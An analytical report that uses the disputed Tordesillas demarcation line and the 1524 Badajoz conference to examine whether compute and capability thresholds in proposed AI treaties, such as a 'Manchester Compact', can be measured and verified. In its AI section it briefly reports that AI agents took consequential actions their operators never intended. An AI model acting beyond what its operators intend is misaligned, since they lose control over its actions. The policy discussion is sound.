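# Treaties whose terms depend on an unmeasurable quantity: the Tordesillas longitude dispute and measurable thresholds in AI agreements

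## The 1494 line and the limits now proposed for AI

The Treaty of Tordesillas, concluded on 7 June 1494, divided the Atlantic Ocean between the crowns of Spain and Portugal, along with any lands their ships had found or might yet find in it. The boundary was a north-south line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, which lie off West Africa. (A league is an old unit of distance, several kilometres long.) Representatives of both crowns swore on the cross and the Gospels to respect the line for ever. Pilots in 1494 could work out how far north or south they had sailed, but they had no reliable way of telling how far east or west, so neither crown could locate the line. Frances Davenport, in her edition of the *Treaty between Spain and Portugal concluded at Tordesillas, June 7, 1494*, judged that nobody at the time could have determined where it ran, and she traced disputes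 over it down to modern times.

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would set a limit at a stated amount of computing power or level of ability. As with the 1494 line, negotiators have reason to ask whether anyone could determine where such a limit falls. This analogy is the report's own argument rather than a finding from the literature, and it may well hold for one kind of limit and fail for another.

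### Why the crowns wanted a line

Christopher Columbus returned in 1493 from his first voyage for Spain and reported islands far to the west. Spain and Portugal both took their claims to Pope Alexander VI. On 4 May 1493 he granted Spain the lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of any of the islands of the Azores and Cape Verde. The line's position was ambiguous because the Azores extend much further west than the Cape Verde islands.

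King John II of Portugal disliked it for other reasons, which Edward Gaylord Bourne gives in his introduction to Blair and Robertson's *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (2004; first published in 1903). John believed that a treaty of 1479 had left ocean discovery to Portugal and only the Canary Islands to Spain. He also thought a line so close to his islands would leave his ships too little sea room on the African route. Bourne finds the first claim hardly valid and the second reasonable. Davenport adds that John was certain there were "famous lands and things" in the disputed waters.

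Talks went badly at first. Spain wanted the Portuguese to keep away from its discoveries, but at Barcelona in August 1493 the Portuguese envoys did not know what those discoveries were, and a grand Spanish embassy to Portugal that November achieved nothing. A line solved this problem because nobody had to list the islands, or even know whether there were any. The two kings settled on an abstract distance because the things they cared about were still unknown. People who draft limits on a new technology are in much the same position.

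In the spring of 1494 the Portuguese asked for a line about halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and the lands Columbus had found. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain could agree without losing the new islands, since Columbus had put them more than 900 leagues from the Canaries. The figure of 370 leagues looks exact, but it seems to have come from roughly halving a rough estimate.

### What the negotiators wrote

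The first clause of the treaty puts the line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands and lets the surveyors reckon the distance "by degrees, or by any other manner", whichever should prove best and quickest. The negotiators did not name an island as the starting point, define the length of a league, or state a number of degrees, and the two sides argued over these gaps for decades. Princeton University Library's account of the treaty attributes the later differences of interpretation partly to the lack of a definition in degrees of longitude. Bourne notes that the text also does not extend the line to the far side of the globe. An antimeridian, the continuation of the demarcation line 180 degrees away, was proposed only a generation later, when Ferdinand Magellan planned to reach Asia by sailing west.

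The duties that depended on this line were definite. Neither crown was to send ships across it to explore, trade or conquer, and a king whose ships found land on the wrong side had to hand it over at once. Spanish ships could cross the Portuguese zone, since they had no other way out, but they had to keep to a direct course. Columbus was at sea again, so the negotiators added a second line, which nobody could locate either. Anything Spanish ships found up to 20 June 1494 would go to Portugal if it lay within the first 250 leagues, and to Spain if it lay within the remaining 120.

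The negotiators knew that someone still had to find the boundary, so the third clause provided for a joint expedition. Within ten months each crown was to send one or two caravels (small sailing ships) to the island of Grand Canary, carrying sailors, pilots and "astrologers", which then meant astronomers as well. The two sides were to supply equal numbers, and some men from each were to sail in the other's ships. The ships would go to the Cape Verde Islands and then due west for 370 leagues, where the experts would fix the line and sign a document that neither crown could ever dispute. If the line crossed land, the parties would put up a row of towers or other markers along it.

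Much of this is good design. With mixed crews, neither king had to trust the other's logbook, and the signed record would have settled the matter. But the treaty tells the experts to measure the distance however they "shall agree", so the negotiators chose the people and left them to settle the method at sea. The methods the negotiators suggested were little help. The heights of the sun and the pole star give only latitude, and counting each day's run in leagues means adding up estimates. Levesque (1992), in *The History of Micronesia*, calls the clause a tall order for lawyers to give to navigators, because no one yet knew how to find longitude at sea.

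The caravels never sailed. On 7 May 1495, a month after the deadline, Ferdinand and Isabella signed a compact that postponed the voyage. (Blair and Robertson give 15 April, the date of a draft.) The monarchs gave two sensible reasons. The experts ought to agree on a method before they left, or they would quarrel about it at sea, and there was no point in going until somebody had found land for the line to cross. The compact therefore called for a meeting of experts on the frontier that September. If either side found land that it thought lay on the line, it could notify the other, and the two would then have ten months to mark the boundary. In the text that Davenport prints, the ten months start only when one side gives notice, so the postponement had no end date, although Levesque describes it as a ten-month extension.

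Mapmakers in both kingdoms were required, under severe penalties, to draw the line on all new charts at the distance the experts settled. By Davenport's account, the main provisions of this compact also came to nothing, and apparently neither monarch planned an expedition to fix the line until 1512. Charts showed the line anyway, and the earliest that survives, the Cantino map of 1502, draws it definitely even though the two kingdoms had never jointly surveyed the ocean it crosses.

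### Why latitude was easy and longitude was not

Latitude is position north or south of the equator, from 0 degrees at the equator to 90 at the poles. One observer with one instrument can measure it from the sky. The northern end of the Earth's axis points close to the pole star, so the star appears near the horizon from the equator and nearly overhead from the North Pole. In between, its angle above the horizon is roughly the observer's latitude. By day, the observer can work out latitude from the height of the noon sun, using a table for the date.

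Longitude, or position east or west, is much harder to find from the sky than latitude. As the Earth turns, the same stars pass over every place on a given latitude. A sailor near the Cape Verde Islands and another far to the west at the same latitude see the same sky, but the western one sees it later, and that delay gives the difference in longitude. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour. If it is noon on board a ship when it is two in the afternoon at the home port, the ship is 2 × 15 = 30 degrees west of home. Finding noon on board is simple, because the sun is then at its highest. But the sailor also needs to know the time at home at that moment, and in 1494 no clock could keep time through an ocean voyage.

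Pilots commonly counted 17.5 leagues to a degree, so the treaty's 370 leagues came to about 21 degrees at the equator, or an hour and 25 minutes of the Earth's rotation. A clock wrong by four minutes would shift the line by 17.5 leagues. A lunar eclipse, which people in both places see at the same moment, could in principle replace the clock, but eclipses are rare and the observers have to compare notes afterwards. In practice pilots used dead reckoning. They estimated the ship's speed and heading, calculated the day's run, and added it to the total. The errors also accumulated, and in open ocean the pilot had nothing to check the total against.

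### What an AI limit would count

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. Training takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, usually counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers stored in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. In a hypothetical training run, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

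A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. A developer that exceeds it might have to notify a government, for instance, or stop. Drafters limit compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is what matters but is harder to measure. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, so the rule applies once a model can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network without help.

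Here, a quantity is measurable if a stated method can determine it within a known error, and verifiable if the other party can check it without relying on the first party's word. A quantity can have one of these properties without the other. In 1494 the negotiators arranged a decent way to check the line's position, using mixed crews, but nobody could measure it. Training compute may present nearly the reverse difficulty, because a developer can count its own operations but a rival government has no obvious way to see the count.

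In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), gave Parliament in September some of the reasons governments might want a limit. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had found that the length of the hacking and other cyber tasks the models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had also taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported cases.

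By the end of November the worry had shifted to AI that builds AI. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the British prime minister read a parliamentary committee a letter from the institute. The institute's officials wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that it is highly uncertain how far the process will go. All of these concerns are about what models do, so a compute threshold, which counts operations, addresses them only by proxy.

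### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had already said in September that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the plan more substance. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the intended agreement the Manchester Compact, to be reached during the 2027 presidency, and lists four guardrails:

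- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of this includes a number. The guardrail on AI incidents uses the word "quick" but sets no deadline, although the same announcement describes a British cybersecurity bill with a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. That is no great fault in a statement of principles. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those standards are one place where measurable terms for the Compact could appear.

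The Compact that would contain these limits may not be agreed. Britain has put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In 1494 Spain and Portugal had to satisfy only each other, and they still left the task of locating the line to a later voyage.

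### Three questions for a treaty limit

Anyone drafting or judging a limit for such an agreement can start with three questions. The first is whether the text defines the quantity precisely enough that two people with perfect instruments would get the same answer. The 1494 text does not. It doesn't specify a starting island, so even with modern geography Levesque can only place the line between 44 and 48 degrees west of Greenwich, depending on where in the Cape Verde Islands he starts. The second question is whether anyone can measure the quantity by a stated method and within a known error. A good clock would have made this possible for longitude, but it would not have settled where to measure from. The third is whether the other side can check the result without taking anybody's word for it.

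## Locating the line: island, league and longitude

The 1494 line had two faults that histories often conflate. Its wording was loose, and longitude was difficult to measure at sea. Naming an island and stating a number of degrees would easily have fixed the wording, but it would not have helped a pilot find out how far west he was. The loose wording moved the line by three or four degrees, while measurement errors often exceeded ten degrees and sometimes a hundred.

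### What the wording left open

To put the line on a map, a surveyor needs a starting island and a number of leagues in a degree. Take Santo Antão, the westernmost of the Cape Verde Islands, at about 17° N and 25.2° W, and the pilots' usual 17.5 leagues to a degree. That figure holds only at the equator. North-south lines draw together towards the poles, so a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude. At 17° N it comes to

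17.5 × cos 17° = 17.5 × 0.9563 = 16.74 leagues.

The line therefore lies 370 ÷ 16.74 = 22.1 degrees west of the island, at 47.3° W. The same sum from Sal, one of the easternmost islands, gives 45.0° W. The Spanish geographer Martín Fernández de Enciso counted 16⅔ leagues to a degree in a book of 1518, and his value moves both results about a degree further west. (In the sailing directions of the same book he used 17½.)

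The table lists these four results beside four placements of the line from the period, which Harrisse (1897) converted to modern longitudes in *The Diplomatic History of America*. The last column gives the antimeridian.

| Basis | Demarcation line | Antimeridian |
|---|---|---|
| Santo Antão, 17.5 leagues to a degree | 47.3° W | 132.7° E |
| Santo Antão, 16⅔ leagues to a degree | 48.4° W | 131.6° E |
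| Sal, 17.5 leagues to a degree | 45.0° W | 135.0° E |
| Sal, 16⅔ leagues to a degree | 46.1° W | 133.9° E |
| Jaume Ferrer, 1495 | 45.6° W | 134.4° E |
| Cantino map, 1502 | 42.5° W | 137.5° E |
| Enciso, 1518 | 45.6° W | 134.4° E |
| Diogo Ribeiro's maps, 1529 | 49.8° W | 130.2° E |

The historical figures are less certain than they look. Ferrer, a Catalan expert whom Ferdinand and Isabella consulted, told them in January 1495 that 370 leagues made 23 degrees, counting from Cape Verde on the African mainland. Later that year he counted from the middle of the Cape Verde Islands and got 18 degrees. For the Cantino map, Harrisse estimated the line's position from the coastline it crosses, because the map's scale of leagues would have put it at 57½° W. He places Ribeiro's line at 49¾° W in his summary but at about 48½° W earlier in the same book.

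Harrisse's conversion makes Ferrer's and Enciso's lines coincide. He assumed that both men used the same league and started from the same island, so he measured the same distance on the real Earth both times. On the globes the two men imagined, their lines stood five degrees apart, at about 42½° and 47½° W, because Ferrer's Earth was a fifth too large and Enciso's about 8 percent too small.

Dawson's *The Lines of Demarcation of Pope Alexander VI* (1899) rejected the idea of rival leagues and held that the sailors of western Europe shared one league of four Roman miles, about 5.9 kilometres. The experts' figures for the number of leagues in a degree ranged from Columbus's 14⅙ to more than 21 for Ferrer because they were guessing at the size of the Earth. The correct number was about 18¾. Dawson measured 370 of these leagues west from Santo Antão and arrived at 45°40′ W. He was surprised to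 come within three miles of Harrisse's figures. The results agreed because Dawson had started two-thirds of a degree further west than Harrisse and used a league about 4 percent shorter, and the two differences cancelled.

If Dawson is right, the league was better defined than the treaty's critics suppose, but the free choice of method still affected where the line fell. If one surveyor had measured 2,190 kilometres and another had converted leagues to degrees at the pilots' rate, their lines would have been about a degree and a half apart, and both would have complied with the treaty. Reference works also differ on the line's position. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* puts it at about 46½° W, and an encyclopedia entry, *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*, puts it between 48° and 49°.

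### One line in two oceans

Each degree the line moved west in the Atlantic gave Portugal more of Brazil. This became a problem when both crowns came to treat the line as circling the globe. Portugal's half then stretched east from the demarcation line, across Africa and India, to the antimeridian. Moving the line west in Brazil also moved the antimeridian west in Asia, towards the Moluccas, the small clove-growing islands, now in Indonesia, that both crowns claimed. Portugal therefore wanted a westerly line in America and an easterly one in Asia, and Spain wanted the reverse, but neither could press its case in one ocean without weakening it in the other.

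Shortly before Magellan's voyage, a Spanish official named Zuazo assured his king that even Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, was Spanish. As Harrisse points out, Zuazo did not see that pushing the line east in Brazil would also push it away from the Moluccas.

Because the treaty did not specify which island to measure from, each government could choose one after it knew which would favour it, and both changed islands as their interests changed. According to Dawson, the Portuguese counted from Santo Antão once they had found Brazil. At the conference of 1524, with the Moluccas at stake, they argued for Sal and its neighbour Boa Vista, and the Spaniards took up Santo Antão. The two sides swapped again in 1680, when they quarrelled over land on the River Plate in South America.

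But the wording alone could hardly have decided who owned the Moluccas. The islands lie at about 127.4° E, and every antimeridian in the table falls east of them, so they are Portuguese on all eight readings. For the islands to be Spanish, the demarcation line had to lie west of 52.6° W. Columbus's value of 14⅙ leagues to a degree, counted from Santo Antão, puts the line at 52.5° W and the antimeridian almost through the islands. None of the more common values puts the line close to 52.6° W.

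An error in the number of leagues in a degree mattered more when navigators used that number to place the islands. From a line at 47.3° W, the Moluccas are 174.7 degrees to the east, or about 3,057 leagues along the equator at 17.5 leagues to the degree. A pilot who logged that distance perfectly but converted it at 16⅔ would have got 183.4 degrees and concluded, in good faith, that the islands were Spanish. A treaty could have fixed a conversion rate, but the islands' position would still have depended on the real size of the Earth.

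### How navigators looked for longitude

In August 1494 Ferdinand and Isabella wrote to Columbus, asking him or his brother to help fix the line, a task they called "a very difficult thing, requiring much science and confidence". Harrisse found no evidence that Columbus answered.

Ferrer offered them two methods, and Dawson prints both in English. One replaced the measurement of longitude with a measurement of latitude, which a pilot could make. A ship would leave the Cape Verde Islands, at 15° N by Ferrer's reckoning, and steer one compass point (11¼ degrees) north of due west. When the pole star stood 18⅓ degrees above the horizon, the ship would be on the line. The geometry is sound, but the ship moves only one league north for every five it moves west, so an error in latitude causes an error five times as large in the distance west. If the course were off by two degrees, the pilot would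 place the line nearly 60 leagues too far east or more than 80 too far west.

Ferrer's other method was a vote. Twenty sailors, ten from each kingdom, would travel in one ship and use dead reckoning to mark their positions on their own charts every six hours, under oath not to compare notes. When the first man believed they had reached the line, the captains would poll the rest and follow the majority. Ferrer admitted that this was uncertain, since it rested on the sailors' judgment.

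Dead reckoning worked tolerably well over short distances but not across an ocean. Spanish maps of 1527 and 1529 show the line crossing the coast of North America near Nova Scotia, at about 60° W. Dawson calculates that this is more than 14 degrees wrong and that the true line never touches North America. He also notes that the maps shown at the 1524 conference differed by 46 degrees.

Charts introduced another error because mapmakers copied compass courses onto them without correcting for declination, the angle between magnetic north and true north, which varies from place to place. Spanish sea charts carried a web of compass bearings and a scale of distances, which pilots used together, as Sandman describes in *Spanish Nautical Cartography in the Renaissance*. If the needle points ten degrees east of true north, a ship that steers "south" by compass for 600 leagues ends up 104 leagues,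 or about six degrees, west of where the chart shows it. The next pilot to follow the same compass course still arrives safely, so nobody notices the mistake. On Portuguese charts, this error shifted Africa and all the lands beyond it to the east.

Magellan's first partner, the Portuguese astronomer Rui Faleiro, hoped to use magnetic declination to find longitude. He knew that declination was zero in the Canary Islands and supposed that it changed evenly to the east and west. Portuguese pilots did use declination to judge their distance from the Cape of Good Hope, but the pattern does not hold over long distances.

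Eclipses gave the best results in theory. Romeu Gaspar (2024), in *San Martín's accurate longitude measurements on Magellan's circumnavigation*, calculates the error for two observers who time the same lunar eclipse. Good astronomers of the period could find local time to within about nine minutes, so the difference between two readings is uncertain by √(9² + 9²), or about 13 minutes, which is roughly 3 degrees of longitude. Real observations were seldom this accurate, and errors above 10 degrees were common even within Europe. European almanacs also listed only the eclipses visible from Europe, so a fleet's astronomer could not arrange a joint observation with a colleague at home.

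The remaining method, later called lunar distances, uses the Moon as a clock hand, since it moves against the stars and planets by about half a degree an hour. An almanac gives the Seville time at which the Moon will pass a certain planet, and an astronomer abroad compares it with the local time of the same event. The method needs no second observer and no eclipse, but it magnifies errors. The Earth turns about 30 times as fast as the Moon shifts, so an error of one degree in the Moon's position becomes about 30 degrees of longitude. Sixteenth-century almanacs typically misplaced the Moon by 0.55 degrees, which Romeu Gaspar estimates added an error of about 15 degrees of longitude, before counting any error in the astronomer's own measurements.

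### San Martín's six attempts

Magellan sailed in 1519 to reach the Moluccas from the east and show that they belonged to Spain. He insisted on taking an astronomer. Andrés de San Martín, who was also a pilot and an astrologer, filled that role and measured longitude at least six times on the voyage. Two of his results were about ten times more accurate than was normal for the century, and nobody could explain them for 500 years.

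San Martín's notes are lost, so Romeu Gaspar relied on later reports. He used modern astronomical tables to reconstruct the sky above the fleet on each date. One chronicler's copy of San Martín's calculation at Rio de Janeiro showed that he used a simplified form of the lunar distance method, and indicated which almanacs he consulted. Gaspar took the likely error in measuring a star's height from trials with replica instruments on a modern sailing ship. He then added up the errors that San Martín's method should have produced on each occasion and compared the total with the recorded result, where one survives.

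| Place and date | Actual error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro, December 1519 | 231.5° | 231.5° (from the surviving calculation) |
| La Plata River, February 1520 | result lost | 118.6° ± 11.5° |
| Gulf of San Matías, February 1520 | result lost | 92.0° ± 11.2° |
| San Julián, April 1520 | 0.6° | 0.1° ± 2.2° |
| Pacific Ocean, December 1520 | result lost | 83.4° ± 10.6° |
| Suluan, Philippines, March 1521 | 2.0° | 3.5° ± 11.3° |

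The figure for Rio is the one San Martín actually calculated. At 4:30 in the morning he noted the Moon 4¾ degrees below Jupiter and concluded that it had passed the planet 9¼ hours earlier, at 7:15 the previous evening. His almanac put the event at 1:10 in the afternoon, Seville time, on the day of his observation. The difference of 17 hours 55 minutes between the two local times placed Rio almost 269 degrees west of Seville, in the Indian Ocean. San Martín saw that this was impossible and blamed the tables.

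The tables were indeed wrong, which caused an error of nearly 79 degrees of longitude. But Romeu Gaspar found a larger mistake that nobody had noticed. The Moon was above Jupiter that morning and had yet to pass it, so San Martín had probably swapped the two readings. That mistake alone shifted the result by about 270 degrees, though without it he would still have been more than 40 degrees off. He had also ignored parallax, the shift in the Moon's apparent position that depends on where the observer stands, which caused an error of about 17 degrees.

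At San Julián, in Patagonia, San Martín used the same method on a solar eclipse. He put the port 61 degrees west of Seville, which was right to within 0.6 degrees. His almanac's error alone would have put him nearly 20 degrees out, but he again failed to correct for parallax, and the two errors nearly cancelled, so correcting for parallax would have made his answer worse. He also had a second almanac, in which a misprint would have put him about 14 degrees out. Romeu Gaspar thinks he set it aside, either because he spotted the misprint or because it put the port implausibly far west.

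The explanation is convincing for San Julián, where two chroniclers report the eclipse. It is weaker for Suluan, because no document records San Martín observing anything there. The longitude comes from the logbook of another pilot, Francisco Albo, and Romeu Gaspar credits it to San Martín because dead reckoning would have been useless after three months on the Pacific. Romeu Gaspar then looked for a celestial observation that fitted the longitude. One of the Moon and the Sun did, while one of the Moon and Mars would have produced an error of about 106 degrees. Even using the Moon and the Sun, the expected error is up to 11 degrees either way, so an error of only 2 degrees was lucky.

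San Martín could tell that his longitude for Rio was absurd, but he had no way of knowing that his result for San Julián was nearly perfect. Because he didn't know how large his error might be, even the accurate result was not a measurement of longitude.

### Where the Moluccas were

Magellan had shown the Spanish king a chart, made around 1519, that placed the Moluccas in the Spanish half. Joaquim Gaspar (2021), in *Chart of the Week*, argues that Magellan had not rigged the chart, although it looks designed to persuade and divides the equator into 183 degrees on each side of the demarcation line, six more in total than a circle has. His evidence is that Portuguese charts of the time put the islands in much the same place. Portugal's own mapmakers, misled by their compasses, had placed the islands in the Spanish half.

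San Martín's result at Suluan was just as awkward for Spain, because it put that island 9 degrees inside the Portuguese half, and the Moluccas lie at nearly the same longitude. Each crown's best evidence therefore favoured its rival, which created a strong temptation to adjust it. Albo's log places all the islands the fleet visited in the region on the Portuguese side, while the diary of Antonio Pigafetta, an Italian nobleman on the same voyage, places them all on the Spanish side. Romeu Gaspar believes Albo, partly because Albo's errors grow steadily with distance from Suluan, as expected from dead reckoning, while Pigafetta's look random. He also cites the chronicler João de Barros, who reported that a sailor named Bustamante had confessed on his deathbed to giving false values in Spain's favour. Barros was Portuguese and had reason to favour this story, but the pattern of errors is independent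 of it.

By modern measurements, the islands were on the Portuguese side. With the line at 47.3° W, they lie about five degrees inside the Portuguese half, and the other three calculated readings put them between four and eight degrees inside it. Dawson states that later measurement showed them to be Spanish, but his own line at 45°40′ W puts the antimeridian at 134°20′ E, about seven degrees east of the islands, which also places them in the Portuguese half.

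Portuguese charts of about 1537 show the Moluccas within a degree of their true longitude. By then the Portuguese had been in the islands long enough to repeat their astronomical observations, and astronomers knew that eclipse results were reliable only when repeated over a long period. Longitude was becoming measurable on land by people who could stay in one place for years, but the treaty of 1494 had given its experts ten months to measure it at sea.

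## Two sides measure the same distance: the Badajoz conference of 1524

In the spring of 1524, Spain and Portugal sent equal numbers of experts to the border towns of Badajoz, in Spain, and Elvas, in Portugal, to settle who owned the Moluccas. (The documents call the Spanish side Castile, the kingdom that held Spain's overseas claims.) Nobody would have reliable observations from the islands until much later. After seven weeks, each side measured the distance to the islands on its own globe, and the results differed by 46 degrees.

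Blair and Robertson print a day-by-day extract that the Spanish historian Juan Bautista Muñoz made from the conference's records in the eighteenth century. Muñoz plainly favours Castile. He writes that the Castilian experts proved one of their points "conclusively", and he calls the Portuguese reasons on it trifling and not worth recording. His opinions about who was wasting time deserve little weight. The votes and measurements he reports are more reliable, since each side had its own secretary recording them.

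### The Treaty of Vitoria

Juan Sebastián Elcano brought the last ship of Magellan's fleet home in September 1522, loaded with cloves from the Moluccas. Within two months Charles I of Spain (the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V) had begun preparing another fleet. Portugal objected, and the two crowns spent 1523 arguing about what their ships were allowed to do before the line was located.

Both crowns said they wanted the line measured, but each rejected the other's terms for suspending voyages until then. John III of Portugal proposed that each crown send two caravels to fix the line, and that neither send a fleet to the Moluccas in the meantime. Charles liked the caravel plan and wanted mixed crews and notaries from both sides on board, but he refused to hold back his fleets because he considered himself already in possession of the islands. By December, Charles's council was offering to suspend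 voyages while a joint court fixed the line. The Portuguese ambassadors answered that they had no authority to discuss half-measures and that Castile should hand over the islands.

Under the Treaty of Vitoria, a compromise signed on 19 February 1524, each crown would appoint three astronomers and three pilots to fix the demarcation line, and three lawyers to decide who was in possession of the Moluccas. They were to meet by the end of March and finish by the end of May. All would swear on the Gospels to put aside "all love and fear, hate, passion, or any interest". Neither crown would send ships to trade in the islands before the deadline, which the two sides' senior lawyers could extend by agreement.

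The negotiators provided no umpire and no way to break a tie. Anything the experts left undecided would stay as it had been before the treaty. Neither side therefore lost much if the conference failed, and Castile even stood to gain, because the ban on voyages would end with the talks. *Las dimensiones del planeta Tierra* (Bañas Llanos, 2024) reports that Charles kept preparing his fleet regardless of what happened at the conference. It also describes an earlier plan to involve a third party, under which Castile, Portugal and the papacy would each have sent a ship to the Moluccas carrying astronomers, pilots and notaries. The plan was never carried out, and Portugal refused to let the pope arbitrate.

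### Five weeks of procedure

The deputies first met on 11 April (6 April according to Bañas Llanos) on a bridge over the Caya, the border river. The Castilians complained to Charles that the bridge had room for only two people from each side, and the conference moved indoors, alternating between the two towns.

The lawyers never reached the question of possession. Each side insisted that the other was the plaintiff and so had to make the case, and they were still arguing about this when time ran out.

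The astronomers and pilots lost nine days to disputes over who could take part. Portugal objected to Simón de Alcazaba, a Portuguese who had entered Castile's service. Charles replaced him on condition that Portugal remove any Castilian subjects from its team. Castile had already withdrawn the pilot Esteban Gómez, and Levesque thinks this was because he had been born in Portugal. The Castilians later alleged that Portugal had feared Alcazaba because he had sailed in Asia and knew where its charts shortened the distances. The two crowns had removed men who had experience in both services and were the most likely to vote against their own side.

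Six experts a side remained. Castile's included Elcano and Hernando Colón, a geographer and book collector who was Columbus's son. Portugal's included Diogo Lopes de Sequeira, who had governed Portuguese India until 1522. On 23 April the attorneys gave them three questions:

- How should they determine the demarcation, and in particular should they work on a flat chart or a globe?
- Where did the Cape Verde Islands lie?
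- From which of those islands should they count the 370 leagues?

Castile voted at once to take the questions in this order. The Portuguese did not vote until 4 May, when they chose the reverse order. The Castilians accused them of wasting eleven days, while the Portuguese said some of the Castilian deputies had not yet received their powers. When the two sides finally discussed charts and globes, they agreed within a day that a globe was better.

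The two sides voted on the starting island on 13 May. All six Castilians chose Santo Antão, the westernmost. They argued that a distance "west of the islands" naturally starts at the last island, and that the Portuguese king of 1494 had wanted the line as far west as possible. That afternoon all six Portuguese chose Sal and Boa Vista, in the east. They argued that the surveying ships of 1494 were to sail from the Canaries and would reach these two first. They added that the treaty's plural, "islands", required a meridian that crossed more than one island, as the meridian of Sal and Boa Vista did. Neither reading is absurd, but all twelve men, under oath, chose the one that helped their own king in Asia.

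On 18 May the Castilians suggested setting aside the question of the starting island and placing the lands and seas on a blank globe. They said this might show who owned the Moluccas wherever the line ran. It was the most useful suggestion either side had made so far, and the Portuguese accepted it.

### Two globes

The experts agreed closely on places that both countries' sailors knew. On 27 May each side stated how far the main Cape Verde Islands lay from the African mainland, and their figures for each island differed by no more than a degree. The next day they brought out globes of the whole world. The Moluccas lay 137 degrees east of the Cape Verde island of Sal on the Portuguese globe and 183 degrees east on the Castilian globe. The true figure is about 150, so the Portuguese distance was about 13 degrees too short and the Castilian distance about 33 degrees too long.

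The table shows who would have owned the islands on each globe. It treats 370 leagues as 22 degrees, as three of the Castilian experts did, and uses each side's figure for the distance between Sal and Santo Antão. The last row uses modern positions.

| | Sal to the Moluccas, eastward | Owner if the line starts from Sal | Owner if it starts from Santo Antão |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese globe | 137° | Portugal, by 21° | Portugal, by 17° |
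| Castilian globe | 183° | Castile, by 25° | Castile, by 29° |
| Modern position | 150° | Portugal, by 8° | Portugal, by 5° |

Each side's globe put the islands in its own half, regardless of the starting island. The experts had spent much of May on the choice of starting island, which made a difference of about four degrees, while their estimates of the distance to the islands differed by 46 degrees. Portugal's estimate was more accurate, and the islands did lie in its half, though by a much smaller margin than its globe showed.

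The Castilians noticed that they could check their distance to the Moluccas against the Portuguese one. Using Elcano's voyage, they had placed the islands 177 degrees west of Sal, while the Portuguese placed them 137 degrees east of it. The two distances should add up to a full circle of 360 degrees, but they add up to only 314. In its final opinion, Castile put the shortfall at about 50 degrees and argued that all of it must come from the Portuguese figure.

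The check was sound, but it could show only that the two estimates together fell 46 degrees short of 360, not how much of the error was each side's. The real distance going west is about 210 degrees, so Castile's estimate was 33 degrees too short and Portugal's was 13 degrees too short. Each side had underestimated the route its own ships sailed, which put the islands closer to its own side of the line.

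### How interest entered the measurements

On 15 April three of Charles's experts gave him a written opinion. They were Tomás Durán, a friar and one of the six deputies, and the pilots Sebastian Caboto and Juan Vespucci. They began by advising Castile to count as few leagues to a degree as possible, because this "suffices quite well for their Majesties' service".

The advice would have worked because sailors knew the length of the route to the Moluccas in leagues. The three men put the distance from Cape Guardafui, at the tip of the Horn of Africa, to the Moluccas at 1,520 leagues. That is 87 degrees at the usual 17.5 leagues to a degree, but 107 degrees at Columbus's value of 14⅙. Castile could therefore have claimed that the islands lay 20 degrees further into its own half without disputing the distances in any ship's log.

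But in the next sentence they set aside their own advice and adopted 17.5, because sailors in both countries used it. The shared convention seems to have restrained them, since it would have been hard to abandon openly. They made up for it by appealing to Ptolemy, the ancient geographer, and identifying an island beside the Moluccas with a cape on his map. This put the antimeridian at the mouth of the Ganges, more than 40 degrees too far west.

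The Portuguese map shown on 23 May gave 62½ degrees for the same stretch from Cape Guardafui to the Moluccas. The true distance is about 76 degrees, so the Castilian experts' figure was 11 degrees too high and the Portuguese figure about 14 too low.

Castile accused Portugal of shortening the distance deliberately. The Castilian deputies said in their final opinion that the king of Portugal had had old charts burned or seized and had ordered mapmakers to shorten the route to Asia. Pilots bound for India had to return their charts to the treasury after the voyage. The deputies also said that the Portuguese had shown the conference a map with only a few capes on it and had locked away another. Castile's witnesses, who were pilots and mapmakers, swore that the Portuguese deputies had cut more than 25 degrees from the distance Portugal used to give.

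The deputies also described an exchange over a globe that the Portuguese brought to Elvas. It already had a reddish line running from pole to pole, 21½ degrees west of Santo Antão, almost exactly where Castile wanted the demarcation line. When the Castilians pointed this out, the Portuguese told the notaries that it was a reddish band like many others on the globe.

The central charge is probably true, although it comes from an opponent whose opinion also cites poor evidence, such as the voyages of King Solomon's ships. Portuguese charts of about 1519 had placed the Moluccas in the Castilian half, which means at least 154 degrees east of Sal even if the line is counted from Santo Antão. Five years later the Portuguese deputies had globes showing 133, 134 and 137 degrees. Compass errors had stretched the older charts, so the distance needed correcting, but the new globes overcorrected by a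 wide margin. If Castile's witnesses were right about the 25 degrees, Portugal had replaced a distance about 12 degrees too long with one about 13 degrees too short.

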